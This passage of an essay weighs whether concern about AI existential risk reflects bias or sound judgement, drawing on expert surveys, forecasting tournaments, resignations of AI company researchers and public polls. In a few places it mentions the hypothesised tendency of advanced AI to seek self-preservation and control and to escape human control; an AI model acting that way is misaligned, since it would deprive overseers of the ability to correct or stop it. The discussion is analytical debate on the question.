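The two camps also differ in how much effort they put into the debate. A critic of effective altruism who doubts AI risk has called this a "motivation gap" and compares it to religion. In the analogy, two missionaries with good arguments and brochures visit a man who has never thought about whether God exists. He waits for atheists to come and give their side, but none do. When he looks for them online, he finds mostly crude jokes and complaints about people's parents, so he concludes that the missionaries are probably right.

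He mistakenly treats the quality of the advocates as evidence about God. People who believe that souls are at stake have good reason to knock on doors, raise money and pay scholars to answer objections, while people who don't believe this have little reason to spend time on the question.

A student who looks into AI risk may make the same mistake. The critic estimated that funders had put about half a billion dollars into AI safety, but found almost no organisation devoted to arguing that the danger was exaggerated. Someone who thinks extinction is likely has an obvious duty to warn people, while someone who thinks it unlikely can read an article or two and move on. Sceptics who write at length tend to have another reason, such as anger, political loyalty or the fun of mocking strange ideas, so their work is often hostile or careless. The critic admitted to writing mostly for entertainment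 and had never earned anything from it.

There is some evidence of this gap in serious writing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that scholars have published hardly any rigorous, systematic case against AI risk, so it reconstructs the main arguments from the popular media. In the podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues found that speakers gave an average of 5.85 premises for a pessimistic conclusion about AI and 5.47 for an optimistic one. They suggest that the pessimists may have felt they had to argue more fully. The difference is small, though, and people who agree to a long interview probably already have plenty of motivation to argue their case.

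The gap can mislead a reader even if nobody is biased. Suppose 100 well-informed people are evenly divided on AI risk, and 40 of the 50 who are worried write about it but only 5 of the 50 sceptics do. A reader will find eight worried writers for every sceptic. The two-camp calculation doesn't account for this sampling bias, because it assumes you picked the people yourself.

Sceptics of AI risk are not necessarily right just because they are quieter. The people who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were also more motivated than those who were unconcerned, and their warnings were correct. The critic recommends asking how strong the sceptical case would look if it had as many full-time advocates as the other side, though this is hard to imagine.

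One reader doubted that money or effort explained much. The reader argued that people who do careful work on either side are mostly dedicated to finding the truth, and that early advocates of AI risk did such work when it lost them money and respect. Another replied that careful work requires motivation, though motivation alone is not enough, and that a thoughtful sceptic with no strong reason to write about AI will write about something else.

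If AI safety laws began to threaten their profits, companies could fund doubts about AI risk, as oil companies did about climate change. The critic thought this hadn't happened yet but soon might. If it does, sceptics will have more money and better arguments, but readers will also have more reason to suspect their motives.

The gap also gives readers a reason not to ignore people with a stake. Barnett says he is one of very few people who have studied the arguments for AI risk in depth and still work openly to speed AI up. If he's right, a reader who follows Laing's advice and discounts him will have trouble finding anyone else who makes the sceptical case as thoroughly.

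## Evidence that could tell bias from good judgement

Either side of a dispute can usually accuse the other of bias, so the accusation alone is weak evidence. If opera lovers were much more likely than everyone else to say that funding opera is best for human welfare, bias would explain that, but so would their greater knowledge of opera. In a footnote to his 2016 essay on suspicious convergence, Gregory Lewis suggested some ways to tell these explanations apart, which can be adapted to AI risk.

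One way to tell bias from good judgement is to compare people by the order in which they met the ideas. Someone who loved opera before thinking about human welfare has a commitment to protect, unlike someone who thought about welfare first. If the early opera lovers defend opera far more often, one of the two groups is probably biased. Researchers could similarly compare people who were already programmers when they first heard the argument for AI risk with people who heard it before choosing a career. If the argument appeals because it flatters programmers, the existing programmers should accept it more readily. Nobody seems to have done this study, so we have only individual stories. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had built AI for decades before they began to worry about the danger, whereas Dario Amodei was discussing it before he had a job in technology.

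Lewis also suggested looking at how the best thinkers change their minds. If they tend to switch from funding opera to funding malaria nets, that counts against funding opera. This is hard to apply to AI because each side thinks its own converts are the careful ones. A fair test has to track people who have shown good judgement on other subjects.

He would also check whether insiders adopt views early that everyone else later comes to share. AI has changed enough since 2015 that this can now be checked, at least for predictions of how capable it would become.

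The Rethink Priorities researcher who accused effective altruism of motivated reasoning wanted to look at the direction of mistakes. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, but motivated ones tend to favour the answer somebody wanted. For example, an outside review of ALLFED, a charity that plans how to feed people after a global disaster, found its work noticeably less cost-effective than the charity's own analysis had. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk in this way, but researchers can check which way people's predictions of AI progress went wrong.

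### Do sceptics know the arguments?

David Krueger complained that AI researchers who dismiss the danger are often ignorant of the case for it. To find out, Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth were AI safety researchers. The results are in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

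Field asked how well people knew several ideas, including instrumental convergence, which is the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself and gain control. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard the name. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.)

About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. These answers are compatible, because a person can think a danger deserves attention and still think that others exaggerate it.

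Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, and some of the answers are consistent with this. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

However, most of the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Its correlation with the belief that researchers should be concerned was 0.09, close to zero. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, but these correlations don't support that.

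Concern about AI risk could also lead people to learn the field's technical terms, rather than the other way around. People who find an argument convincing are more likely to keep reading about it. Safety researchers learn the vocabulary at work, and few of them would have taken the job if they weren't worried. Knowing a field's terms also doesn't show that its predictions are reliable, since astrologers know the terms of astrology better than astronomers do.

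Field's survey included a small experiment that helps choose between these explanations. Participants read one of four short passages, picked at random. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely moved, whichever passage people read. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, a clear explanation from someone as respected as Russell should have made some difference. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

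Knowing the name of an idea is also a poor measure of understanding it. Most participants didn't know the term "instrumental convergence," but 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea.

The survey is more useful as a test of the claim that believing in AI risk flatters people with technical skills. If it does, the engineers who build AI should find the belief especially attractive. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the risks are overstated, and the average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. So most people with the relevant skills did not hold the belief that supposedly flatters them. A critic could answer that engineers' interest in protecting their salaries outweighs the flattery. That is possible, but then the flattery seems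 to influence only people who become safety researchers, and self-selection explains their opinions just as well.

These figures come from a small and unusual sample. Only 18 participants worked in industry. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed didn't reply, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship that also paid for the survey.

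### Specialists and superforecasters

Superforecasters come closer to the independent judges that Lewis's test needs, because they earned their reputations on other subjects and few have careers that depend on AI. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams for months, and could win money for being accurate and persuasive.

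The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

A specialist who took Vavova's advice would have been worried that the superforecasters thought the danger was much smaller, since they had an excellent record, access to the same arguments and little to gain either way. But superforecasters knew less about AI, and they are used to questions that resolve within a year or two, where it is usually right to predict little change. That habit might mislead them about a technology that is changing fast.

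In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups spent two months reading and discussing each other's best arguments. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The groups were much closer when asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30 percent and the worried group at 40. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous.

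In 2025 the institute scored the 2022 forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

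This is some evidence that the specialists knew something. It also goes against the idea that they believed whatever would make AI important, because people who want a technology to matter should overestimate how fast it improves. But 8.6 percent was still a poor forecast. A person can also underestimate how quickly AI will improve while overestimating how dangerous it will be.

The institute also found that people who made better short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about extinction. So the comparison gives a reason to trust the specialists a little more on the speed of progress, which had been one of the sceptics' main reasons for calm, but it doesn't show which group's estimate of the danger we should adopt.

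### What the people who warned gave up

A statement against interest deserves extra weight only if the speaker lost something by making it, and the loss is often smaller than it appears in headlines.

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he did so to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). A year later he told interviewers at the University of Edinburgh that he had left because he was old, and had used the opportunity to warn people. In a 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he had left mainly because he was 75, wanted to retire and was making more mistakes when he programmed, but had chosen the exact date so that he could speak freely at a conference. He also said Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, but he thought he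 would have censored himself if he had stayed.

These accounts fit together, since one reason can explain why he left and another why he left when he did. But they make the departure a much smaller sacrifice than it first seemed. Hinton gave up a half-time job that he wanted to retire from anyway, and he was already rich. Google had bought his company for $44 million in 2013, Fortune (2023) reported. (He told the podcast that he had sold it to make sure his son, who has learning difficulties, would always be provided for.)

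Hinton's regret about his own work is better evidence, because someone guided by pride would have enjoyed being proved right. When he was a student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, nearly everyone told him that neural networks were a waste of time, and he spent the next fifty years proving them wrong. Yet he told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it.

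He can also give reasons for changing his mind, though they may not be good reasons to expect a catastrophe. A Google system called PaLM explained why a joke was funny, which he had always regarded as a landmark, and he realised that digital systems can share what they learn far better than brains can. Both reasons came long after he had built his career.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more. He resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that its leaders would handle very advanced AI responsibly. The company wanted departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, with about $2 million at stake according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. He estimated that the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

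In the end he kept his shares. Quartz reported that after documents describing the policy leaked to Vox, OpenAI dropped it and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He therefore didn't lose the $2 million, but his decision is almost as impressive as if he had. A person's sincerity is best judged by what they expected to lose when they decided, and he had little reason to expect that OpenAI would drop the policy.

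Still, he risked the money for the right to criticise one company. Someone who thought that AI would never threaten humanity, but that OpenAI was badly run, might have done the same. The link between his sacrifice and AI risk comes from his stated reason for resigning, which was the danger of what OpenAI was trying to build.

Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. If he had stayed, he would have owned some by the time of the record flotation in November. Mills notes that most other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, presumably with their shares already secure.

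Coxon pointed out that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's value, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. If frightening statements make AI companies more valuable, as some critics say, he could profit from his own warning. That seems a strained explanation for the warning, because it prompted a promise of legislation that would be bad for the shares. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a law to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

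Coxon's account is better evidence of his own fear than of any misconduct. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

Evan Hubinger's case is harder to interpret because he kept his job. When he backed Coxon, he also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superhuman machine under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes two popular interpretations, that he had made a terrible blunder or that Anthropic was using fear as marketing just before it went public. Telling investors that the company can't control its future product would be strange marketing. But investors bought the shares eagerly, so it isn't clear that he lost anything by making the statement.

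Some people who worked on AI risk have also criticised the argument for it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who had both done alignment research, argued in 2023 that AI would be easy to control and put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1 percent. In 2022, Katja Grace published a long list of gaps in the argument for AI risk while running an organisation that depended on interest in the subject. All three risked annoying friends and funders, though people with their skills can find other work, and Grace remained worried about AI.

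None of them risked anything like Kokotajlo's $2 million. But this comparison is unfair to sceptics, because charities that campaign against AI risk don't pay their staff in shares. Someone who leaves such a charity after deciding that AI is safe has no shares to give up, and may get a raise. Journalists also have little reason to write about a researcher at an AI company who became less worried and stayed. Large sacrifices are therefore evidence that some worried people are sincere, but we can infer very little about sceptics from the lack of equally large ones.

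### Matthews changes his mind

Dylan Matthews, who helped to start the argument about motives, wrote in April 2026 that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong eleven years earlier.

He now thinks he should have taken seriously the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society. He doesn't think his mistake was failing to share the attendees' views of its dangers, and he points out that they disagreed about those dangers then and still do.

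He blames the mistake on two habits of thought. He had assumed that if AI mattered so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He has since concluded that such institutions are worse at prediction than he believed. He also thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist" and looked down on anything that sounded like futurism.

Neither of these concerns why other people believed in AI risk. He neither retracts nor defends his old suggestion about their motives. He could have been right about their motives and wrong about AI, if they reached a correct conclusion by luck.

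Luck becomes a less likely explanation if the same people keep being right. Matthews cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters from the community he had criticised, who predicted AI developments in 2025 at the end of 2024. He calls their predictions very accurate and says their main mistake was greatly underestimating how much AI companies would earn. Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 report many readers thought wildly optimistic about the speed of progress, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. When Matthews wrote, investment was on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion, 25 to 35 percent more than projected.

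These forecasters seem to do well on the Rethink Priorities researcher's test, because their mistakes didn't make AI seem more important than it was. But Matthews chose the examples after seeing the results. He also mentions the Extropians, earlier futurists whose speculation he says went badly wrong, and they would have made a worse impression. A proper test would score every prediction the community made in, say, 2015.

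The people Matthews remembers from the 2015 conference are also a selected group. They include Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who shapes Claude's personality, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. Matthews says that they made a heavy personal bet on AI and that it succeeded. But he doesn't recall everyone he met, and the ones whose bets failed would be easier to forget. Their success doesn't refute his old suspicion either, since believing in AI did eventually make some of them rich and important, though they could hardly have counted on that in 2015.

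Matthews discloses an interest of his own, as he now works for Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety. He doesn't say whether he changed his mind before or after he took the job. Admitting a famous mistake is embarrassing, but less so when your new colleagues have thought for years that it was one, so his endorsement shouldn't count for much by itself. His examples are more useful, because anyone can compare the predictions with what happened.

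One reader of the essay, who did not have that interest, made a similar concession. The reader had expected AI to come to nothing but now accepted that the safety community had been right about its progress, and if anything too cautious about it. But the reader saw little evidence that the community had made AI any safer.

### What the public thinks

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Most Americans don't write software, own shares in Anthropic or go to effective altruism conferences, so a wish to be the hero with the right technical skills can't explain such widespread concern, and people can worry about AI without it.

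The poll also makes it harder to believe that fear is good publicity for AI companies. Seventy-four percent of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 86 percent wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed development. If the companies hoped to impress the public by frightening it, they failed, though they might still have impressed investors.

But the poll can't show that technologists reached their own opinion by good reasoning, because the public may have got the idea from them. Coxon's warning had reached more than 100 million people three weeks before the poll. That warning can't be the whole explanation, since Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of voters already thought AI would probably cause human extinction in a poll taken in May and June. By then, though, Hinton and others had been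 issuing warnings for three years, and films had shown murderous machines since the 1960s.

Jain's poll also suggests that many people hold this belief rather lightly. Only 6 percent of the 3,008 voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Matthews was writing about people who ranked AI risk above global poverty and planned their careers around it, which very few members of the public do.

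The public has its own reasons to dislike AI. Axios notes that Americans were already unhappy about jobs, electricity bills and data centres before extinction became a popular topic. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) survey, people on lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat and people on higher incomes as a benefit, although the questions were about daily life. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI may find it easy to believe the worst about it.

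Politics seems to matter too. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent and 44 percent. Both groups lived through the same progress in AI, so unless liberals paid more attention to it, at least one group's opinion must depend on something besides the evidence, perhaps on which politicians and billionaires they associate with the technology.

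People also mean different things when they say they are worried about AI. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. The argument that impressed the programmers in 2015 was mainly about machines escaping human control, so much of the public's concern is about a different danger.

A poll could test the charge against programmers more directly by asking people what they do for a living and how much they know about AI. If programmers were more worried than equally well-informed doctors, lawyers and biologists, knowledge of AI would not explain the difference, and the bias that critics allege would be one possible explanation.
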